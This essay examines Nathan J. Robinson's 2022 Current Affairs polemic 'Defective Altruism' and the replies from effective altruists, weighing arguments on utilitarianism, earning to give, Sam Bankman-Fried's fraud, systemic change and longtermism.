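# Nathan J. Robinson's "Defective Altruism" and the Replies from Effective Altruists

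## The essay and the movement it attacks

Nathan J. Robinson, editor in chief of the American socialist magazine *Current Affairs*, published his essay "Defective Altruism" there in September 2022. It criticizes effective altruism (EA), which is both the idea of using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good and the movement based on that idea. Robinson thinks the movement rests on bad moral philosophy, ignores politics and has turned from real suffering to imaginary dangers, above all artificial intelligence. He advises anyone tempted by it to become a socialist instead.

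### Where effective altruism came from

The argument behind the movement is decades older than the movement. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked his readers to imagine someone who walks past a drowning child to avoid getting his clothes muddy. Nearly everyone finds that abhorrent. Singer then asked how the passer-by differs from a well-off Westerner who spends money on luxuries while children die of poverty abroad. Those children are farther away, but he saw no reason why distance should matter. If it doesn't, even ordinary spending looks bad. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of an EA manifesto for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan gives the examples of a trip to the cinema and a second pair of shoes.

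Singer gave people a reason to donate, but his argument did not settle where the money should go. Two hedge-fund managers set up GiveWell to find out which charities could show that they worked. Around the same time, two young Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, promised to give away most of their lifetime earnings, with MacAskill keeping £20,000 a year and Ord £18,000. In 2009 they started Giving What We Can, which asks its members to give at least a tenth of their income. They believed that the choice of charity greatly affected how much good a donation did. MacAskill estimated in 2015 that $3,400 spent on insecticide-coated bed nets would save a life, and that a pound could do about a hundred times as much good in a poor country as in a rich one.

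80,000 Hours, which MacAskill set up in 2011, applies the same thinking to jobs. It is named after the number of hours in an average career. Its early suggestion that graduates go into banking and give away much of their pay was controversial. Effective altruists call this approach "earning to give".

Much of this comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, a scholarly review of Singer's and MacAskill's books, describes both men as utilitarians who also try to persuade people who are not. To compare options whose results are uncertain, effective altruists use expected value: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. MacAskill once did this for an Oxford student deciding whether to go into politics. About one in thirty politically ambitious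 students on her course had become MPs. He combined those odds with an estimate of the resources an average MP controls and put the expected value of her attempt at £8 million, which was enough to justify it over her other options.

Part of the movement turned from poverty to existential risk by doing the same calculation with bigger numbers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the concept, estimated that 10⁵² people might live in the future if humans learn to travel between the stars and to run minds on computers. Even if that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, the expected number of future people is 10⁵⁰. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10³⁰ lives, far more than any malaria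 charity could save.

This kind of reasoning contributes to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary says it grew out of a programme that first focused on poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms. The change was visible by 2015, when, according to Srinivasan, talk of existential risk took up much of a three-day EA conference at Google's headquarters. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, moved from evidence-backed poverty work to AI because, he wrote, "the stakes are just that high".

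### Robinson and his case

Robinson says he first heard about EA around 2013. The pitch was that people have a duty to relieve suffering, that many charities never properly check whether they are relieving any, and that donors should find the ones that do. He found this "rather compelling" and thought GiveWell made a lot of sense, but he disliked the urge to turn moral decisions into arithmetic and then maximise the result. He also supports animal rights, which he counts among the important issues that effective altruists work on. But he held that view without their help, and he asks what else the movement has to offer him.

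His timing was good. MacAskill had just published *What We Owe the Future*, a book-length case for longtermism, and had been the subject of a New Yorker profile. Donors had committed some $46 billion to EA causes, most of it, Robinson noted, in pledges from the same few billionaires. Within weeks one of those billionaires, Sam Bankman-Fried, saw his cryptocurrency business collapse, and Simon van Zuylen-Wood (2022) was asking in New York magazine, *Is Effective Altruism Now Defective?*

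Robinson starts with the name, which he finds smug, then turns to the career advice and the utilitarianism that he thinks produced it. He draws on the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argued in *Why I am not an effective altruist* that followers must either dilute the utilitarian "poison" in their philosophy, which also dilutes the philosophy, or swallow it whole. Robinson next turns to politics, complaining that the movement's two leading manifestos, by Singer and MacAskill, tell readers how to donate and choose careers but leave out organising campaigns such as Fight for 15. The later part of the essay covers longtermism, the modest priority that 80,000 Hours gives climate change, and the fear of superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. He ends with his alternative: "There's already a form of effective altruism, and it's called socialism."

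A reader can accept some of these charges and reject others. Someone could think the worry about AI absurd and keep buying bed nets, or reject utilitarianism and still want charities to measure their results. Hoel approves of most of what effective altruists do but objects to the underlying philosophy. Robinson objects to both, so he has more to prove.

Robinson is rude and often funny. He finds many of the movement's beliefs "offensive, bizarre, and often outright deranged" and calls it "a billionaire-funded cult". He gives effective altruists no credit for meaning well, arguing that Lyndon Johnson may have meant well in Vietnam too. In his last footnote he proposes, "only partly" tongue in cheek, that effective altruists prove their sincerity by writing large checks to Current Affairs.

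Other critics on the left had already made parts of this case. Srinivasan argued in 2015 that EA leaves the world's institutions as they are and takes an interest in power only to align itself better with it. Crary argued in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) that the movement has succeeded because it is compatible with political and economic institutions that cause some of the harms it treats. The intellectual historian Émile P. Torres, in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), called longtermism a secular religion that justifies the social preferences of elites.

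Robinson draws on Torres's writing in Current Affairs throughout his section on longtermism, and he later interviewed Torres for the magazine in *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023). Robinson and Srinivasan both took the 80,000 Hours careers quiz, seven years apart, and it recommended consulting to both. When they changed their answers to say they were bad at maths (Robinson added science, writing and public speaking), it recommended politics to her and the civil service to him.

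### The objection to the name

"Effective altruism as distinct from what?" Robinson asks. He supposes the answer is everybody else, who must either not care about other people or be helping them wrongly. He admits that we all presume our own moral views are right, but he thinks people who call themselves Effective Altruists have gone further and made an identity out of being better than others. In his view, they might as well have called themselves the Better And Smarter People Movement. He points out that "Super Hardcore Do-Gooders" was an early placeholder for the name. He concedes that it was apparently a joke, but he thinks the final choice means essentially the same thing.

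MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, recalls that the founders spent a painfully long time choosing a name. In October 2011 he wrote to colleagues that they needed a word for "someone who pursues a high impact lifestyle", and that the current one, "do-gooder", was terrible. They also needed a name for the organisation that would sit above Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. The *Timeline of effective altruism* records that they voted for "Centre for Effective Altruism" that December. People outside that group took longer to settle on a name. A blog post of the time, *A Name for a Movement?*, lists rivals such as Smart Giving, Optimal Philanthropy and Efficient Charity, and an update from February 2013 notes that "Effective Altruism" had prevailed. The founders wanted a label for a kind of person from the start, which helps Robinson, since it means he isn't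 inventing the identity he makes fun of.

The name "effective altruism" describes an aim that anyone can share. It doesn't imply that other people want to help badly or don't want to help at all. "Evidence-based medicine" is a similar name, and it stings because some doctors were in fact prescribing treatments nobody had properly tested. Effective altruists also make a factual claim, that a lot of well-meant giving achieves very little, and answering them requires looking at what charities achieve. Robinson half agrees with them on this point, since it was the part of the pitch he liked.

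Robinson makes the same sort of comparison himself. The line under his headline reads "Socialism is the most effective altruism", which is a bolder claim than the name he mocks, "effective altruism". Anyone who recommends one way of helping over another implies that the other does less good. It's hard to see why that should be a fault in MacAskill when it isn't one in Robinson.

He is on firmer ground with the noun for a person. Someone who practises effective altruism is trying to do something, while "an effective altruist" sounds like someone who has managed it. People inside the movement have worried about this too. *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, a post from within the community, urges readers to avoid calling themselves effective altruists at all. According to *Some quick notes on effective altruism*, about half the participants at a 2019 forum for the movement's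 leaders said they did not identify as effective altruists, though they were happy to call themselves feminists, say, or atheists. (The author doubts that the wording was everyone's main reason.)

*What effective altruism means to me* defends being so public about trying to do good. It argues that people take their moral cues from those around them, so openness encourages others to try, and keeping quiet for fear of seeming boastful would be selfish. That is a decent reason to tell friends about a donation, but a weaker reason to adopt a flattering label, because friends can hear about the donation without it. So Robinson's complaint about branding is fair, and plenty of effective altruists share it, but it has no bearing on bed nets or AI.

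### How effective altruists received it

The essay got two short threads on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The poster who started one called it a polemic and "pretty hack-y", biased towards socialism and full of quotations out of context, but granted that it had some more substantive points. One was that ranking climate change as a second-order problem "isn't a good look" for a movement that hopes to recruit in countries where floods and failed crops are already common. The same poster wanted statistics on whether EA is as white and male as its critics say. One commenter, annoyed with his own side, wished that EA organisations would defend earning to give instead of backing away from it.

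Another commenter found the whole thing sad because Robinson, "as I understand it", had once been sympathetic to EA, and this had played a part in his advocacy for animals. This second-hand account only partly matches what Robinson writes. He says he liked the first pitch but "never felt inclined to be an Effective Altruist".

The person who started the other thread considered the essay one of the most thorough assessments of EA by an outsider and asked for rebuttals. The replies were brief. One dismissed the essay as the usual complaints about utilitarianism plus some misunderstandings of economics, and another linked to a philosophy student's response.

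Effective altruists had received Srinivasan's review much more warmly seven years earlier. The forum's *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* opens by calling it some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time, and asks members to try to learn from it. Srinivasan had talked at length with MacAskill before publishing, and she told her readers that halfway through his book she set up a regular donation to one of the charities he endorses. Robinson made no such gestures, and readers who wanted an excuse to ignore him could find one in almost any paragraph of his essay.

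The way the essay was written also put off some people outside the forum. In December 2022 the Data Ethics Club, a discussion group, read it with members of Bristol's EA society. Huw Day (2022) reports that the article felt biased and very long, and that a more balanced one might have been more convincing. His summary, also titled *Defective Altruism*, was produced with ChatGPT's help. The group was not hostile to criticism of EA, and one participant described the movement as "a libertarian cult".

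No leading figure in the movement seems to have published a long, point-by-point answer to Robinson. But effective altruists and their allies have written many replies to other critics, and these include the best available answers to several of his charges. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan answered an earlier group of academic critics, whose commentaries he found "derisive and contemptuous in tone yet weak in argument". To his knowledge, none of them rejected the goal of preventing suffering and early death among the world's poorest people. The year after Robinson's essay, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) responded to another well-known writer in *Freddie DeBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism*.

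## The charges against moral arithmetic and private charity

### Hoel's dilemma

Robinson borrows his main philosophical argument from Erik Hoel. *Why I am not an effective altruist* begins with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people would divert it. Hoel then imagines a surgeon with five dying patients who cuts a stranger's throat in an alley and gives them the organs. The surgeon also trades one life for five, but almost nobody approves. Utilitarians can accept what the surgeon does, which Hoel calls swallowing the poison, or they can add rules against it. He compares those rules to epicycles, the small circles that Greek astronomers added to save the theory that the planets go round the Earth. He thinks utilitarians who add enough rules end up with advice like "help humanity", which almost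 no one disputes.

Robinson thinks this "completely devastates" the philosophy behind EA, and he adds examples of his own, including a lecture called "Invest in Evil to Do More Good?", which suggests that a climate foundation might hold fossil-fuel shares. The shares rise when the world burns more fuel, so the foundation would have the most money when it most needed it. Robinson finds this not much different from letting a billionaire set a homeless man on fire in exchange for donating enough to save 1,000 lives, though he admits he has never heard an effective altruist defend that bargain. The two cases look very different to most people. Buying shares from another investor burns little or no extra oil, but setting the man on fire kills him.

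The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, rejects both of Hoel's options. He calls the thinking behind EA "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits", meaning that helping people should be one of your central projects, alongside whatever other duties and limits you accept. Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person can still prefer a charity that saves ten lives to one that saves a single life. Jeff McMahan agrees in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*. Singer's original case for giving relied on one widely shared intuition and a demand for consistency, so refuting utilitarianism doesn't refute it. Most people believed in both kindness and a ban on murder before they had heard of utilitarianism, so the ban is hardly an epicycle added to kindness.

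The remaining charge is banality. "Who can say no to identifying cost-effective charities?" Hoel asks. Mark Goldring, then chief executive of Oxfam GB, came close to saying no in 2016. He said that applying EA's approach to all of Oxfam's programmes could exclude the people who most needed help, such as children in South Sudan, where getting a child into school costs far more than in Bangladesh. Chappell replies that if, hypothetically, the same money could educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan would leave 900 more children without schooling. Whichever man is right, their disagreement shows that the principle can be disputed.

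Donors also underestimate how much their choice of charity matters. According to Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life*, people tend to think the best charities are about one and a half times as good as the average one, while experts think the difference is much larger. A principle is still worth stating if nearly everyone accepts it but few people apply it.

Hoel also objects to the sums themselves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that some number of hiccups must add up to something worse than one person being torn apart by sharks. Hoel replies that goods and evils are only partially ordered, meaning that we can rank some pairs but not others. His example doesn't quite show this, because he imagines humanity voting to save a girl from the sharks instead of curing hiccups, which is a very firm ranking. The voters reject adding up small harms until they outweigh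 a terrible one. Comparing one child's life with ten children's lives doesn't require that kind of addition, although comparing a life saved with a thousand slightly higher incomes does.

So the dilemma fails as an objection to the idea of effective altruism. It has more force against some effective altruists, because McMahan concedes that many or even most of those who write as effective altruists are utilitarians. Robinson suspects that they accept the repellent conclusions but avoid mentioning them. Their career advice is a good place to check this, since early effective altruists stated the awkward conclusions openly there.

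### The law student and her replacement

Robinson once heard a graduate student who sympathised with EA tell a law student not to become a public defender, a lawyer the state provides for defendants too poor to hire one. He said she should instead join a corporate firm and give most of her salary to an anti-malaria charity. Robinson says the argument implied that refusing would practically make her a murderer of the people her donations would have saved. She got angry, and he took her anger as proof that she couldn't face his logic.

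The argument depends on replaceability, the claim that what you add by taking a job is the difference between what you achieve in it and what the person who would otherwise have had it would have achieved. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, and if the runner-up would have saved nine, she adds only one. If she took a lucrative job instead, she would also be replacing someone, but that person would probably have given little away, so almost everything she donated would be extra.

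The numbers in this example of the law student's choice are illustrative, except for the cost of saving a life. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives estimates from $3,500 per life saved for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for bed nets. At $5,000 per life, donating $100,000 a year would save 20 lives annually. Suppose that her work as a public defender would do as much good each year as saving 25 lives. If her replacement would do 90 per cent as much good, she adds the equivalent of 2.5 lives saved a year. If the replacement would do half as much good, she adds 12.5. With these numbers, defending people does more good than donating only if the replacement would do less than a fifth as much good as she would, or if the post would stay empty.

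The estimate for the corporate job can change too. If the lawyer she displaces at the firm would have given $20,000 to the same charities, her 20 lives become 16. If there is an even chance that she never donates, the original 20 become 10. Somebody also has to decide how many lives a year of fair trials is worth. The figure of 25 above was arbitrary, which illustrates what Robinson dislikes about turning moral decisions into arithmetic.

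The simple version of replaceability also has a flaw. As Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, pointed out early on in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), one replacement sets off a chain of others. If the law student becomes a public defender, the runner-up has to work somewhere else, perhaps at a legal clinic for tenants, and displaces someone there. Counting the whole chain could make the public defender's job look considerably better.

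Replaceability also matters less to MacAskill's argument than its fame suggests. He guesses that a typical graduate does 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. Her donations can pay for two charity workers (a factor of two), each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined (a factor of ten), and half the good she would have done there would have happened without her (another factor of two). Multiplying these factors gives 40, and the choice of charity is by far the largest.

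### The camp guard

Robinson thinks this reasoning could be used to argue for becoming a concentration camp guard, provided that the job pays well and someone else would take it if you didn't. An essay in his magazine, Current Affairs (2019), had already rejected a similar excuse, "just doing my job", from people who chose the role and could have left it. Robinson knows that MacAskill calls camp guards "reprehensible" and work for an oil or arms company merely "morally controversial", but he asks how anyone is supposed to draw that line.

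MacAskill defends two claims in the paper. His Weak Claim is that a well-paid, innocuous career plus large donations is typically better than working for a charity. His Strong Claim is that taking a controversial job is often better still if it pays more. His main example is an engineer at a petrochemical company. She causes no more carbon emissions than her replacement would, so nobody is worse off, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. He refuses to extend this argument to hit men, camp guards, drug dealers and child traffickers. He says that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work, that it would weaken her influence on others and might discredit earning to give, and that the moral reasons against it are much stronger.

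A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog disputes the point about sensitive people, citing Hannah Arendt's view that evil is usually banal. The appeal to stronger moral reasons is more serious, but it is hard to reconcile with the petrochemical example, because a guard who is slightly gentler than his replacement also leaves no prisoner worse off. MacAskill himself praises Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews.

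Robinson is right that the paper has no clear line, but only the Strong Claim needs one. MacAskill's innocuous careers include pharmacy, flying planes and actuarial work, and a reader can accept those and still refuse to work for the oil company. Chappell takes roughly this position. He limits earning to give to permissible jobs and thinks the case for it is then "both true and widely neglected". MacAskill also gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm and used the pay to support Marx.

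80,000 Hours has since moved away from the Strong Claim and now advises readers to avoid seriously harmful jobs in nearly all cases, even when the good they could do with the money seems to outweigh the harm. Robinson attributes the earlier softening to optics, and quotes MacAskill's admission that giving the banking argument so much prominence "may have been a mistake". The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who regretted the retreat thinks the graduate student is basically right, once you account for the effect on salaries in the field and for how good a worker you are. The commenter asks critics to imagine telling ten thousand parents that their children will get no malaria pills because working as a stock trader violates the categorical imperative.

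Chappell argues that if you talk one person out of giving an extra $50,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities, you are causally responsible for about ten deaths a year. This is close to the accusation in Robinson's story, though more politely worded, and law students would probably react to it just as badly.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

When Robinson's essay came out, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the most successful person earning to give. 80,000 Hours had profiled him favourably as someone inspired by its arguments. Robinson put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $22.5 billion and described FTX as "a business helping people commit fraud". FTX collapsed that November. Robinson added an update saying that Bankman-Fried had lost 94 per cent of his wealth in a day, and advised readers to stay away from crypto. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud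 and conspiracy over the billions he had taken from customers, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Peter Singer responded while the story was still breaking. In *Has the FTX Debacle Discredited Effective Altruism?* (2022), he maintains that the end sometimes justifies the means, since we honour people who lied to the Gestapo about the Jews they were hiding. But he calls the alleged deception at FTX unnecessary and unjustified, and says Bankman-Fried should have learned from earlier financiers who ruined themselves by breaking the law. This answer is odd because most people think it's wrong to take customers' money even if you're certain to get away with it, while Singer mostly explains why it was a bad bet. Chappell's version of EA, which leaves room for firm limits on harming people, gives the more natural reply.

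Replaceability doesn't excuse the fraud either. It covers only harm that would have happened whoever took the job, and there is no reason to think another founder would have taken the deposits. The fraud is a bigger problem for what MacAskill wrote about corruption. He counted entrepreneurship among the innocuous careers, and the danger he saw was that rich colleagues would make a donor selfish. One of his remedies was to tell so many people about your plan to give that backing out would embarrass you.

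Bankman-Fried did announce his plan, to Forbes among others, which made him easier to trust. MacAskill was among those who trusted him. According to *What We Owe the Past*, he texted Elon Musk in March 2022 to suggest Bankman-Fried as a partner in buying Twitter. When Musk asked if he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

One fraud doesn't show how earning to give usually turns out, but any tally of the practice's results should include Bankman-Fried's fraud as well as the $132 million his fund had granted by June 2022.

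### Taxing the rich

Robinson thinks it is simpler to get a tax on Wall Street passed, "so that the state just reaches into their pocket", than to take a job there and donate for 30 years. A tax doesn't depend on donors staying committed until they retire. He contrasts this with the seven-step plan against poverty at the end of Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, in which the only political step is to ask your representative to direct foreign aid to the world's poorest people. He puts the chance that Singer's plan will end poverty at "approximately nil".

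The philosopher Brian Berkey (2017) gives the standard reply to this systemic change critique, which holds that EA favours private charity over changing institutions, in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*. Critics who say that political reform would help the poor more than charity are making a claim about what works, and if they are right, EA's own principles favour reform. Singer had given a similar answer in Boston Review in 2015, writing that effective altruists who are shown a better strategy "will then adopt that strategy". Robinson accepts this logic, granting that "you could technically be a socialist Effective Altruist", and says he shares that imaginary person's conclusion. He objects to the movement as it exists, because he thinks its leaders know little about politics and spend their time on how rich people should give.

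This is a better objection, because we can check it against what people do. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi also directs the critique at EA's methods rather than its principles. As Chappell summarises him, Broi thinks effective altruists are biased against causes with increasing returns, where each extra contribution achieves more than the last. In a strike, for example, the first hundred workers may win nothing, but the next hundred may close the factory. Chappell sees only an ordinary disagreement about the facts, and expects big EA funders to pay for systemic change if they are given compelling evidence. But such evidence is hard to get before a movement has won.

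Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose each activist raises a campaign's chance of winning a $10 billion tax by 1 in 100,000. Each activist then raises $100,000 in expectation, the same amount the imaginary lawyer gave away in a year. If the government spent that money as well as GiveWell's charities do, it would save 20 lives, as many as the lawyer's donations. If each activist instead raised the chance by 1 in 10,000, the figure would be 200 lives, and at 1 in a million it would be two.

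How the state spends the money matters just as much. If it spent everything on domestic programmes that did a hundredth as much good per dollar, the 20 lives would shrink to the equivalent of a fifth of one. If the tax were collected every year for a decade, the benefit would be ten times larger. Robinson estimates neither the odds nor the value of the spending, and without some idea of both, "far more effective" is a hunch. Effective altruists who prefer bed nets are also relying on a hunch about politics, but they at least have evidence from trials of the nets.

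Berkey points out that effective altruists already accept long odds when they work on existential risk, so they can't consistently dismiss a political campaign merely because it will probably fail. By the same reasoning, critics who favour long-shot reform need a reason to reject other long shots. He adds that reform takes time, so the people it helps will often not be the people who are dying now. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he asks whether a doctor shouldn't treat a wounded soldier rather than only protest against the war.

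The doctor comparison, which McMahan also uses, works only if the treatment doesn't prolong the war. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, McMahan takes that worry seriously when development economists raise it. He reports their evidence that aid can keep discontent at a level dictators can contain and free up a government's own money for weapons. He thinks effective altruists can ignore many of their philosophical critics, but not these economists. Robinson's essay would have been stronger if he had used their evidence.

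He would also have had to address what the charities have achieved. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, the organisation directed $427 million to programmes in the year to January 2026 and expects them to save about 86,000 lives, counting only grants whose main aim was to prevent deaths. The money will also pay for about 16 million extra bed nets. GiveWell projects that its grants for 2026 will approach or exceed $1 billion. These figures make it hard to agree with Robinson that EA "offers nothing", even if he means, as his headline says, that it offers nothing to movements for global justice.

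Some EA money does go into policy. Berkey cites work on American criminal justice by Open Philanthropy, the large EA-aligned funder now called Coefficient Giving, and GiveWell's All Grants Fund can pay for efforts to change policy. But 39 per cent of the money GiveWell directed in 2025 went to malaria and 12 per cent to vaccination, and none of the causes in its breakdown resembles a campaign to tax the rich. Funding policy specialists is also different from building a mass movement. Robinson is largely right on the narrower charge that EA takes little interest in mass politics.

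Events since Robinson's essay have also shown how much governments matter. When the United States and other countries cut foreign aid in 2025, GiveWell approved 25 emergency grants worth $53 million, which covered only a small part of the lost funding. It is reasonable for a socialist to conclude that the main fight is over control of the state, and equally reasonable for a donor to conclude that children shouldn't have to depend on the outcome.

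Robinson's alternative is to join the Left, do the tedious work and "add your small drop to the bucket". He mentions housing, labour organising, climate and journalism, but doesn't say which of them most needs more people. The effective altruist Jeff Kaufman had already raised this problem with an earlier socialist critic in *Anti-Capitalist Effective Altruism* (2015). He accepts that the poor suffer under capitalism and asks how socialists should use their time or money to improve the world the most. Anti-capitalist projects presumably vary in effectiveness as much as charities do, so somebody ought to compare them. Kaufman thinks that socialists who tried might agree with some of GiveWell's recommendations, since people can organise much more easily when they don't have malaria.

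## The charges against longtermism and its ranking of problems

### Old news or a strange doctrine

When MacAskill explained longtermism to the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein, he made it sound almost impossible to reject. Future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and so we should try to make their lives better. Robinson agrees with all of this but sees nothing new in it, because philosophers have discussed "intergenerational justice" for decades and socialists, he says, are also trying to build a better world for future people. He concludes that what longtermism really adds is a set of strange ideas about how many people there should be. If we must maximise wellbeing, the argument goes, we should have as many descendants as possible. That leads MacAskill to "a moral case for space settlement" and Bostrom to colonising the universe and running colossal numbers of simulated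 humans.

Robinson's main source here is Torres, who warned Current Affairs readers in 2021 not to confuse longtermism with ordinary long-term thinking. Robinson also draws on Torres for quotations about climate change and global poverty, and for the comparison of longtermism to ideologies that sacrifice living people to a glorious future. Robinson opened their later interview for Current Affairs by worrying that they agreed so much they might forget to explain themselves.

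Longtermists don't have to share Bostrom's plans for the universe. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* points out that Ord proposes a "Long Reflection" in which humanity would decide what to do with its potential. Supporters would put off large-scale space settlement and the re-engineering of human beings until the reflection was over. But MacAskill argues for space settlement in *What We Owe the Future*, so Robinson hasn't invented the position.

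The worry about unborn generations is also older than effective altruism, and people on Robinson's side of politics once took it up. The New York Review of Books recalls that Jonathan Schell, whose writing on nuclear weapons helped to inspire the peace movement of the 1980s, counted the generations who would never exist among the losses in a nuclear war. He wrote that human extinction now would be "a death in the cradle". The philosopher Derek Parfit developed the idea in *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. So someone can hold a position between Robinson's two options, thinking it would be terrible for humanity to end early without wanting the largest possible population.

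### Ignoring the first thousand years

Strong longtermism goes further and holds that effects on the far future matter most when we choose what to do. MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, set it out in the 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They claim that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is among the few with the best expected effects on the very distant future. A second version of the claim is about what we ought to choose. They take the very distant future to begin "a surprisingly long time from now", perhaps 100 or even 1,000 years.

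The case for prioritizing extinction risk depends on the size of the future and on whether anything we do now can affect it. Suppose we expect 10 trillion people to live if humanity survives. At $5,000 per life, $1 million spent on bed nets saves 200 people. If the same money cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save 10,000 lives in expectation, but if it cut the chance by one in 100 billion, it would save only 100. The choice between the two options therefore depends on a difference in probability too small for anyone to measure.

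Robinson quotes the paper's most notorious sentence, according to which we can often "simply ignore all the effects" in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers". In context, the sentence explains how to compare options under the definition just given. Events in the next century can still matter under this method, since a nuclear war in 2040 would count enormously if it changed the world in 3040. But the suffering of the people it killed would hardly affect the calculation, which is what Robinson objects to.

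Robinson was quoting an old version of the paper, and the passage explained a definition that had been replaced a year before he wrote. In August 2021, *New Global Priorities Institute working papers* (Global Priorities Institute, 2021) announced "significant revisions" to the paper, including a new definition of strong longtermism. The revised version, *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), limits the claim to the most important decisions people face today. Robinson should have mentioned the change, but doing so would not have weakened his argument much. Thornley's *Summary*, a short guide to the revised paper, still describes its thesis as the view that the most important feature of our actions is their impact on the far future.

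Some effective altruists dislike the thesis too. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* argues that giving the near term any substantial share of the value shifts the burden of proof. For a strong longtermist, almost any project that lowers extinction risk in expectation is worthwhile. On a weaker view, the benefit has to be shown to justify the loss to people alive now. In the comments, Yudkowsky addresses the fear that Torres and Robinson share. He writes that people have a taboo against committing atrocities for a brighter tomorrow because the atrocities happen and the brighter tomorrow almost never follows.

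### The repugnant conclusion

The demand for as many descendants as possible comes from the total view, which holds that one population is better than another if its total wellbeing is greater. On this view, adding happy people makes the world better. The view leads to what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with superb lives, each with a wellbeing of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. Another has 2 trillion people with lives barely worth living, each with a wellbeing of 1, for a total of 2 trillion. The total view ranks the second world as better.

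Robinson describes the conclusion as the idea that maximising the number of people matters more than ensuring that their lives are good, which isn't quite right. If those 2 trillion people had a wellbeing of 0.4 each, their total would fall to 800 billion, and the smaller world would be better on the total view. But on that view, enough extra people can make up for any loss of quality, as long as life stays worth living, and most people find that hard to accept.

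Robinson says MacAskill "entertains" the repugnant conclusion, which if anything is too mild. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says he inclines towards accepting it, and he argues for it without assuming the total view. His argument can be illustrated with the numbers above, starting with the 10 billion people at 100. The first step raises each of them to 101 and adds 1.99 trillion people at 0.4. This looks like an improvement, because the original people are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. The second step gives all 2 trillion people a wellbeing of 1. This looks like another improvement, because the total rises from about 1.8 trillion to 2 trillion and the inequality disappears. The second world therefore seems better than the first.

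Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of those steps, or deny that two improvements in a row make an improvement. MacAskill acknowledges that many philosophers do so. Because he is uncertain, he suggests a compromise in which a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some low threshold. This also has odd results. If the threshold is 2, the world with the 2 trillion people at 1 is worse than an empty one, although each of them has a life worth living, and 2 trillion people at 3 would still be better than the original 10 billion.

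Robinson could refuse to derive population ethics from simple premises. A commenter in *a harmful idea*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, argues that nobody should do so, because human values aren't simple. That is a reasonable response to questions about worlds of 2 trillion people, but it is less helpful when we have to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction.

### "Let the manatees have the planet"

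Robinson is relaxed about human extinction. "Let the manatees have the planet, I say!" he writes, adding that he cares more about good lives for the humans who exist than about keeping humanity going forever. This is close to a person-affecting view, which holds that making people happy matters morally but creating happy people does not.

Robinson returned to the manatees in Current Affairs' *We Should Be Neither 'Anti-Natalist' Nor 'Pro-Natalist'*, a reply to the journalist Elizabeth Bruenig, who wanted the left to encourage people to have children. He writes that if our species goes extinct "in the very long run", he doesn't consider it "a matter of moral concern". He softens this a good deal in the next few lines, where he says that he doesn't want humans to go extinct, that our job is to care for whoever does "show up in the world", and that climate catastrophe and nuclear war are the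 most urgent threats to humanity's future.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum calls Robinson's indifference "crazy, nihilistic and anti-human". Its author imagines a button that would massively improve the life of everyone on Earth but guarantee human extinction in 200 years, perhaps by sterilising everyone. They wouldn't press it, because extinction would end all human relationships, culture and accumulated knowledge.

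Robinson too could refuse to press it, because the last generation would grow old with no one younger to look after them, and he says he wants whoever exists in the future to live well. A cleaner test is a case in which a future population freely decides to have no more children and nobody suffers for it. Torres sees nothing wrong with that, while the forum post says it would still be bad. Their disagreement here is about what matters.

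The same post argues that people who reject the total view must still care about the future. Most person-affecting views count the interests of people who will exist whatever we do. Even someone who cared only about people alive today would have to think about the next generation, because today's children will eventually need working-age people to support them. Savings alone couldn't support them, since money is worth little when hardly anyone is producing anything to buy.

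This argument weakens as we look further ahead. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so almost none of the people alive after a few generations will be people who would exist "whatever we do". Strict person-affecting views therefore give little guidance on how to treat the people of the year 3000. Robinson avoids this problem because he cares about future people whoever they are.

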